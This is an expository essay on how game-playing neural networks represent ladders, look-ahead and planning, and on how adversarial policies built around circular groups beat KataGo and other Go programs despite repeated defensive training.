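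They began with AlphaZero's searches. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with a clearly worse one. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line, they looked for a list of weights $v$ such that

$$v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^-$$

at every step, with as many of the weights as possible equal to zero. The result is a direction that separates the good plan from the bad one. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed.

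This produced many candidate concepts, including some that applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than 20% of a concept's positions. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the earlier version on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the others. They considered a concept useful if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

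Schut and colleagues also wanted concepts that were new to people. For each concept, they checked whether its direction could be rebuilt more accurately from the internal numbers for AlphaZero's own games than from those for human games. They dropped the 27.1% of remaining concepts that failed this test. The test is objective, but passing it doesn't show that no human has had the idea. They acknowledge that a new concept may combine familiar ones in an unfamiliar way.

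Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and tried to find the best move. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, then tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts, without any explanation of what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
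|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit 7 of 16 puzzles.)

Everyone improved, and together they solved 47% of the puzzles, up from 25%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But with that mix of gains and losses, the usual formula can't give a standard error much below 0.3, so the average is less certain than it appears.

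The study also had no comparison group that solved the second set of puzzles without studying the first set's solutions. The second set may have been easier by chance, although the puzzles were divided at random. The players might also have learned a more general habit of looking for strange moves when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for hidden ideas all the time, but they can't rule it out and call the study a proof of concept.

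One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. A grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated to e3. The benefit of this detour appears several moves later, when White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and get the better position. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king, and White would be lost without that pawn move.

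Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

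## How one network judges ladders

The ladder is a good test of whether a network computes a rule or only matches familiar shapes. The stones at the start of a ladder look the same whether the chase will succeed or fail, because the outcome depends on what lies in its path, perhaps on the far side of the board. Beginners learn to work this out in minutes, and a short program can do it by following the chase to its end, as GNU Go does.

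Most ladders can also be judged without playing them out. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, players discuss the "rule of six", which says that only stones in a diagonal band six points wide can affect the outcome. One player suggests that a network could find the nearest stone along each diagonal and check whose comes first. Either method is far shorter than a list of every possible ladder. A network that used one of them should change its answer whenever a blocking stone moves onto or off the path, at any distance and in any direction. A network that matched shapes would probably do well on common ladders and badly on rare ones.

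### Strong programs that misread ladders

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, and some similar programs never learned them completely. A prototype of Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, but Facebook AI (2019) acknowledged that the system never fully mastered ladders. The accompanying paper, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), came with a test suite of difficult ladders. According to extracts in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, the researchers tested the program on 100 ladder positions throughout its training. Its ladder play generally improved until they reduced the size of the training steps, then got worse before recovering. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move helped, but the program still made mistakes.

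A search can miss the end of a long ladder because each simulation adds only one position to the tree. If the search also explores side branches, even a few thousand simulations may not reach the end. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* points out that KataGo avoids this problem with its hand-coded ladder inputs.

Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, has no such inputs, so it has to learn ladders from the stones alone. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela, an Australian 3-dan amateur, tested seven of its networks from different stages of the project. In one position, White could start a working ladder at G4. In another, the corner was the same, but Black had stones at the far end of the ladder's path, so G4 was a mistake.

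| Residual blocks | Probability of G4, working ladder | Probability of G4, broken ladder | Choice in the broken ladder after 2,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (earlier) | 28% | 29% | C3 |
| 5 (later) | 54% | 57% | C3 |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | C6 |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | G4 |
| 15 | 88% | 93% | G4 |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | G4 |
| 40 | 97% | 3% | H3 |

The first six networks recognised the start of a ladder, but the blocking stones had little effect on their policy heads, which gave G4 almost the same probability in both positions. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions without search.

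Oddly, the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks still chose the losing move after a search, although weaker networks avoided it. The later 5-block network needed about 500 visits to follow the ladder far enough and reject it. The 10-block network gave Black's escape only 34 visits. It stopped partway along the ladder, at a position where its value head gave White a 79% chance of winning. (The earlier 5-block network deserves little credit for avoiding the broken ladder, because it also rejected the working one.)

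A policy head that treats every ladder as promising can still be useful, because the search can check whether the ladder works. But this check is reliable only for ladders that start near the current position. If a ladder appears ten moves into a variation, the search may give it too few visits to correct the policy head's error.

The 40-block result comes from a single ladder, and the two positions differed in three corners. The network might have learned to associate black stones in the upper right with failed ladders, without tracing the ladder's path. One player proposed moving the blocking stones one point at a time to see whether the network's evaluation changed when the ladder's outcome did.

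Another player, Dave Sigaty, found a mistake by a later Leela Zero network in the same opening. After White started the working ladder, Sigaty placed a black stone that broke it. White needed to deal with the threatened escape, but the program preferred a local answer to the new stone and, after 1.3 million visits, had examined the escape only three times. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, White's estimated winning chance fell within 2,000 visits. As with Lee Sedol's wedge, the search had neglected a move that the policy network gave a low probability. A 15-block KataGo network handled the position in 252 visits.

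### Replacing numbers inside the network

These tests show when a network gets ladders right, but not what inside it produces the answer. In 2023 Haoxing Du, an intern at the research organisation Redwood Research, investigated this in Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels each. Du used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a board with a working ladder and record its internal numbers.
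2. Run it on a board that is identical except for a stone that blocks the ladder, and record those numbers too.
3. Run it on the first board again, but replace the numbers in one chosen place with those from the second board.
4. Let the later layers recalculate everything that depends on the replacement, and check how much the output has changed.

If the output barely changes, the chosen place had little effect on it. If the network now treats the open ladder as blocked, that place carries information that changes the output. A probe can't establish that effect. Patching is also limited, because combining numbers from two boards can create a state that no ordinary position would produce.

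Du built 50 pairs of boards and measured the probability of the move that continues the ladder. On average, the logarithm of this probability was −0.925 without a blocking stone and −3.375 with one. These figures correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%, so the network did distinguish the two cases. The effect of a replacement is the share of this gap that it covers:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{open}}}{\ell_{\text{blocked}}-\ell_{\text{open}}},$$

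where each $\ell$ is an average log probability. An effect of 0% means that nothing changed, and 100% means that the network responded as if the stone were there.

Replacing one channel, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, enough to reduce the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6% without changing the stones in the input. This replaced only 1,805 numbers, one for each of the 361 points in each of the five blocks. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

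The network also evaluates the ladder about as early as it can. Information can travel at most two points per block, so in one of Du's examples the blocking stone could affect the values at the ladder move only after at least four blocks. By the fifth block, channel 118 had very different values with and without the stone.

The network reaches its verdict so early that it probably doesn't play the ladder out internally. In the first section's example, the ladder from D4 takes about 20 moves to reach the blocking stone at K10, but information from K10 can reach D4 in three blocks. Placing the stones one after another would probably take many more layers. A shortcut, such as checking for stones along the diagonal, fits the early verdict better.

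In another test, Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder. This completely changed the network's move probabilities but left channel 118 almost the same, which also suggests that the channel indicates whether something stands in the path a ladder would take, even when there is no ladder. Some other part of the network has to recognise the ladder itself and combine the two facts.

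### What remains unexplained

Nobody has worked out how the network computes channel 118. Du identified 154 places that contribute to it in the first four blocks, spread over 89 channels. Together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, less than half of the channel's own. The later processing is also spread over many channels. When Du replaced each channel throughout the network, 152 of the 256 had an effect of more than 1%. So the calculation narrows to one channel early on, but the steps before and after it are too complicated to write as a short rule.

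Channel 118 is also limited to ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and another participant in a Redwood training programme found that the network is about equally good at the other three directions but handles each one separately, with a similar early indicator for each. A person who understands a ladder in one direction can turn the board to understand the others, but the network had to learn the same relationship four times.

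Du's boards showed ladders already under way, with only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less well. This is probably because strong players rarely play ladders out, so long ladders hardly ever appear in the training games. The tests also used only the simplest kind of blocker, a single stone in the path, whereas real ladders can pass close to several stones of both colours.

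By the test set out above, Leela Zero does more than match the local shape, because a distant stone changes its evaluation of the ladder. But it lacks the general rule, because its evaluations aren't reliable for ladders of every length.

Results on ladders from real games are less impressive. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks to imitate strong amateurs. They then froze each network and trained an extra output to predict whether the fleeing stones would escape. On 166,500 new ladders, half of which ended in escape, the output was right 59% of the time for the purely convolutional network and 80% for the one with three transformer blocks. Undecided answers counted as wrong, so the 59% may understate how much the convolutional network had learned about ladders.

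Ten residual blocks can carry information across the whole board, so limited reach alone doesn't explain the convolutional network's problem. In one position, Ju and colleagues found that the other network's attention linked three fleeing stones with the friendly stone they could connect to. Even so, the better network misjudged or failed to decide one ladder in five.

### Looking ahead without a search program

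A shortcut may be enough for ladders, but many tactics depend on an exact sequence of moves. The best evidence that a network can consider future moves in a single pass comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) turned off Leela Chess Zero's external search and studied its policy network, the transformer that treats each square as a separate item. Without search, the network is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

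They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

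To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle that altered the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weak one. They then patched one square at a time. Replacing the numbers for the third move's destination in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle produced an average reduction of only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

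They also found how some of this information travels. One attention head (one of the attention calculations that run side by side in each layer) often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, when a rook made the third move, blocking information from its destination in the "rook heads" usually damaged the network's answer.

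A probe trained to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies only to puzzles that the network solves and that have one clearly best line, not to ordinary games.

These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but they don't establish that it runs a general search. It may instead have learned many combinations, each with its own conditions. For the knight sacrifice on g6, one condition would be that a rook can reach h4 safely, so patching h4 would also hurt a network that relied on learned combinations. Unfamiliar combinations should distinguish the two explanations, because a general method would still work on them. The shared attention heads suggest at least some general machinery, but Jenner and colleagues didn't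 test this kind of generalisation, or whether the network compares several lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined alternative lines in 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares that one line needed often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it considered both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could predict the seventh only weakly. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head that carries information back from the third move mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. In puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, no single head had a large effect. A uniform search procedure would probably not depend so much on the kind of tactic.

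Skill also seems to affect which layers influence a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes an eight-layer network whose playing level can be set without changing its weights. At higher settings, the attention heads that influenced its choice of knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) tended to be in deeper layers.

### Finding the right move and playing another

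Look-ahead inside a network doesn't guarantee a correct move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports on the same chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The researchers fed the output of each layer directly into the policy head to see which move the network would favour at that stage. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer, but the full network chose a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

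The look-ahead mechanism was still active in these positions. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified made the correct move less likely. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its value head rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

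The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which helps in most games but not in these puzzles. When they altered the internal numbers to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had previously got right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which tend to work in puzzles, and not from removing an override.

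When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move, so the training method was not directly at fault. The network would have learned to play these moves if such positions had come up often enough in training, but they probably never did. Long ladders cause Leela Zero trouble for much the same reason.

Even a checkmate on the next move can get lost during a chess network's computation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated every layer of a newer Leela Chess Zero network with simpler features, such as one that marks the squares a bishop can reach. They suppressed these features one at a time to see which affected each candidate move. Different moves depended on largely parallel chains of features, which fits Cruz's evidence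 that the network evaluates several options.

In one position, White could checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% for a pawn capture. It had correctly combined the queen's attack with support from a bishop on d3. Lin and colleagues traced the lower probability to features that overweighted a defensive problem around White's pawn on g2. This explanation rests on a single position, but it resembles the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles.

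### A planning method that researchers can describe

Researchers have a much fuller account of planning in a simpler game, Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that plays without an external search. The network is recurrent, so it uses the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal numbers forward from one step to the next. The researchers found a plan in those numbers that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start, which gave it extra time to calculate, and training had rewarded this.

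A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explained how the network builds the plan. Certain channels each stand for a direction. A high number at a point in one of these channels means that if a box gets there, the network will push it in that channel's direction. The filters between these channels extend a path one step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative numbers mark obstacles. The network learned this method without being programmed to use it, and a person can follow it in the weights.

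The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it can continue a path by applying the same layers again. Leela Zero passes the board through its 40 blocks only once per evaluation, so it has to judge a whole ladder in a fixed number of layers. The 2024 study extended the Sokoban network to levels much larger than those it was trained on, whereas Leela Zero's judgement got worse when a ladder was merely longer or shorter than usual.

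## Why circular groups fool the programs

Long ladders give Leela Zero trouble partly because strong players seldom play them out. Circular groups are also rare, and they cause much worse mistakes in much stronger programs. A circular group is a large group whose stones form a connected ring around other stones. KataGo often lets such a group die when one simple move would save it, and an opponent who knows this can make it happen in game after game.

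### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found this weakness without looking for it, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a small network to win against one fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, whereas a network in ordinary self-play learns from both sides' moves. It also used a modified tree search, which took KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy network instead of the attacker's. The attacker therefore needed to run KataGo, but it had no access to KataGo's weights.

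The attacking network started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against a strong program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won by exploiting the scoring rules. Computer programs usually play under rules that count every stone left on the board, even a hopeless one. The attacker scattered stones through KataGo's territory, and KataGo's raw network passed without capturing them, which ended the game with the attacker ahead. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its legal moves lie in territory it holds unconditionally, a test related to Benson's theorem. They then repeated the training, and the new attacker targeted circular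 groups.

With the passing rule switched off again, KataGo lost all 1,000 games it played without search. At 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of another 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

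The attacker is nevertheless a bad Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. It then played more than 2,300 games in a month on the KGS server and was ranked around 17 kyu. A single rating scale can't describe these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

### How a game goes

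In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse move by move, the attacker played White against KataGo, which searched 1,600 positions per move. White's opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began to build a square of four stones that any experienced player would call dead. White's other stones mostly stayed on the second and third lines, which left the centre to Black.

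From move 74, White used the dead stones as bait. Black's stones already surrounded them, and over more than a hundred moves White surrounded Black's stones in turn, until a black group in the upper left formed a closed ring. Black could have saved the group until White played move 189, and someone who had played for a few months might have found a move that did so. KataGo played elsewhere, White closed the last way out, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the outcome.

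In such games, KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% until very late. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before White captures the group. The attacker's estimates change more gradually and are less extreme.

More search helps, up to a point. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. At 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers can adapt. After training against opponents that searched more, the attacker increased the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion. Its value head probably misjudges the later positions too, so searching further doesn't correct the mistake.

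Other programs have the weakness too. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, with no further training and with its search still treating every opponent as KataGo. Those win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run by someone else, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine stones would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used circular groups against several more programs, including FineArt.

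Pelrine's plan was to build a small group for the program to surround, then enclose the stones around it and make their capture certain before the program defended them. The exact moves differ from game to game, so the programs must be misjudging a whole class of positions rather than one particular sequence.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu proposed an explanation soon afterwards, based on how a network might count a group's liberties. Liberties decide who wins when two groups are trying to capture each other.

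An ordinary program counts liberties exactly with a method called flood fill:

1. Mark any stone of the group and put it on a list.
2. Take a stone off the list and check its neighbours. Mark each unmarked stone of the same colour and add it to the list. Mark each unmarked empty point and add one to the count.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

The marks make this exact. However the group twists, the program never counts the same point twice.

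A convolutional network keeps no such list. Each layer can only pass numbers from a point to its neighbours, so Wu, in a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong, compared the network to a game of telephone. A stone might in effect tell its western neighbour how many liberties lie to the east, including its own, and the neighbour would add its own liberties and pass the total on. In symbols, the number that stone $i$ sends to its neighbour $j$ in round $t+1$ is

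$$m_{i\to j}^{(t+1)}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}^{(t)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of empty points next to stone $i$ and the sum covers the stones of the group next to $i$, apart from $j$. All messages start at zero. Each stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus everything its neighbours last sent it.

Take three black stones at C3, D3 and E3 with nothing around them. C3 and E3 each touch three empty points and D3 touches two, so the group has eight liberties. In the first round, D3 sends C3 a 2, and C3's estimate is 3 + 2 = 5. In the second round, D3 adds the 3 it received from E3 and sends 5, so C3's estimate becomes 8. After that no message changes, and all three stones have the right answer. The method works on any branching shape, because each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. (At a bend, one empty point can touch two stones, but a 3×3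 filter could correct for that locally.)

Now put 16 black stones in a ring, along the edge of the square with corners at C3 and G7. Inside are eight white stones around an empty point at E5. White also occupies every point next to the outside of the ring except B5, E8, H5 and E2, so flood fill gives Black four liberties. For comparison, suppose the stone at G7 is white. The other 15 black stones still form one group, still enclose the white stones and still have the same four liberties, but the ring is broken. The stone at C5 would arrive at these estimates:

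| Rounds of passing | Broken ring | Complete ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 32 | 4 | 17 |
| Exact count by flood fill | 4 | 4 |

The estimate settles in the broken ring once the messages reach the two ends. In the complete ring, messages about the liberty at H5 reach C5 from both directions in the eighth round, so C5 counts that liberty twice. The messages keep circulating, and each full lap adds another eight to the estimate. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had 40 blocks, which gave it easily enough layers for this to happen.

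The miscount also explains why KataGo neglects the danger to the ring. White needs only four more moves to capture it, and Black can prevent this by playing at E5, which captures the eight white stones. If the ring had 17 liberties, Black could safely delay that move.

To avoid the error, a network would have to record where each liberty came from, or which part of the ring a message had already passed through. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and that training provided almost no incentive to learn it. By his estimate, large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. One comes up in professional play every few years and makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole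 shape.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that convolution and a shortage of examples are the main reasons for the failure, even if the details of the explanation are wrong.

### Liberties or eyes

A miscount of liberties may not be the only problem. KataGo's input already marks the stones that have one, two or three liberties, which should at least help to correct a miscount once a group is down to three. Yet KataGo's estimate often stays high until the move before the capture.

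A miscount of eyes might explain the error better than a miscount of liberties. A commenter on Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out that having many liberties does not guarantee safety, because a surrounded group without eyes eventually dies if the stones around it are alive. But in the training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever is near them. A network that passed partial eye counts around a ring and added them up would therefore rate the group as completely safe, as KataGo does.

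Wu discusses eyes in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players judge whether an eye is real by checking the four points diagonally next to it. In the middle of the board, if the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can capture some of the surrounding stones and force the owner to fill it. The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, in which two strings of stones form a loop and meet at two eyes. Both eyes look false, but the group lives because each string touches both eyes, so the opponent would have to fill both to capture either string. Benson's procedure correctly finds that the group is alive, since each eye counts as a vital region for both strings. This is the opposite error, because a living group looks dead, but it also comes from a local rule that holds for nearly every group except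 those in a loop.

### The evidence for Wu's account

The best evidence is that the mistake depends on the ring itself. Across many positions from the attacker's games, Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited the board to break the ring, even when he left the inner group surrounded, as in the G7 example. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the group inside.

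Wang and colleagues ran similar tests and recorded the network's internal values. In one position from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. At layer 26, two or three channels had clearly different values across the whole board, while earlier layers had no comparable difference. The difference was fainter when the group in the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared when the ring was broken in both versions and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone.

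The same channels also changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on circular groups, so they are probably related to the error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels may not be its source. They compared the numbers in the channels but did not patch them from one board to the other. Du used patching to show that channel 118 affects Leela Zero's judgement of ladders.

Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another reproduction of AlphaZero, on positions with circular groups, and all three badly misjudged the positions. The programs were trained separately but share a design and a training method, so they may have learned the same shortcut.

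All this supports the claim that rings cause the error. It is much weaker evidence for double counting, because nobody has found the messages or running totals inside a network. In the same forum discussion, Du mentioned that a group in Redwood's training programme had looked at a problem related to liberty counting and had made little progress.

### Training on more rings

If rings are too rare in training, adding some should help. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with circular groups, which he had picked by hand from the attacker's games. He included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would not learn to treat every ring as weak. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits per move.

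This protection did not last. Wang and colleagues resumed training the attacker against the improved network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. The attacker still used a ring, but placed it along one side of the board instead of in a corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further, along with two others, by training new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the computation used to train each attacker, including the earlier attackers it started from, as a share of the computation used to train its target.

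| Target | Attacker's share of computation | Target's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, a year of added positions | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further positions | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same network | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
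| The same network | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network, different attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

(The first share is 10% and not 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

The December 2023 network also lost 91% of its games at 512 visits to an attacker that didn't use rings. KataGo would let it capture two stones where a player normally recaptures one at once. But recapturing would have recreated an earlier whole-board position, which the rules of these games forbid, so one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. KataGo's input marks moves that are illegal for this reason, but the rule matters so rarely that training probably did little to make the network account for it. A moderate amount of search usually corrects this mistake, because the problem is only a few moves ahead.

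In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May the attacker that exploited the gift of two stones won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the win rate of the one that used rings had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training an older attacker. After the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train KataGo, it was winning 75% of its games. The new rings were larger and more elongated.

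### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

The second defence uses this exchange as a training method. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original attacker until KataGo's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. They did this for nine rounds in all. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the current attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

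The method worked fairly well within the exchange. Each new version of KataGo, given at least 16 visits, usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, although it rarely won every game. The last attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

A more demanding test used an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It started from an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned to use rings, and developed its own ring attack using less than 5% of the defender's total computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repeated training offered some protection when combined with search. However, the defended network was weaker in ordinary games, losing 66% of them to the unprotected KataGo of 2022 at 4,096 visits.

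All the attackers in this experiment used circular groups. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. In most of the attacks, Black can simply capture the inner group, which has few liberties. Yet each variation beat a network that had trained on the others. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them all, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

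### A transformer with the same weakness

If the trouble comes from relaying counts through 3×3 filters, a network that doesn't relay them this way might avoid it. In 2023 Wu was unsure whether this would work. Tseng and colleagues tried it with a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, which they trained entirely on games it played against itself. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the network's estimated rating at 32,768 visits per move was comparable to those of the best professionals. With more search, the network beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and won one of two games against Ryan Li, a 4-dan.

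The original attacker had never trained against a transformer, but it beat one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. It plays like a 17-kyu amateur, so it can't have won those games through general skill. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

One of those games, described in *Vision transformer*, shows that capturing the inner group doesn't always save the ring. The transformer completed its ring on move 248 and captured the stones inside on move 255. The attacker then played back into the empty space and set up a new inner group. The ring was beyond saving by move 283 and was captured on move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand.

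This attack took a lot of computation relative to its target. Training the transformer took only 563 processor-days, about a quarter of what the original attacker's training had taken. The extra training against the transformer alone took roughly 400 processor-days, nearly three-quarters as much as the transformer's own training. A transformer trained for as long as KataGo might be harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem.

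The result shows that a network can have this weakness without being convolutional. Part of Wu's account therefore fails as a general explanation, because attention can combine information from opposite sides of a ring in one step, without relaying it from stone to stone. KataGo's convolutional networks may still double-count as he described. The transformer might have learned to relay counts along connected stones anyway, or it might use some other shortcut that fails on the same shapes.

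The other part of the account, the shortage of examples, is unaffected. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this shortage. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits may never have its rings attacked, so nothing in training would show that it misjudges them.

Architecture still seems to affect how often the error occurs. Ju and colleagues also tested their networks from the ladder experiments, which mix transformer and convolutional blocks, on positions from 24 of the original attacker's games. The attack's estimated chance of success was about 70% against a purely convolutional network and about 24% against the mixed one.

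### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's public training has continued with circular groups among its starting positions, and by July 2026 volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on such positions in general.

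His reason is the number of combinations. Even without rings, a race between two groups to capture each other depends on how many liberties each has, how many they share, whether either has an eye and how big it is, whether there is a ko, and whether other groups are involved. Each factor multiplies the number of cases, and a large ring can occur in any of them. Added examples can cover most of the combinations an opponent is likely to try, but an opponent trained for the purpose can search for the rest.

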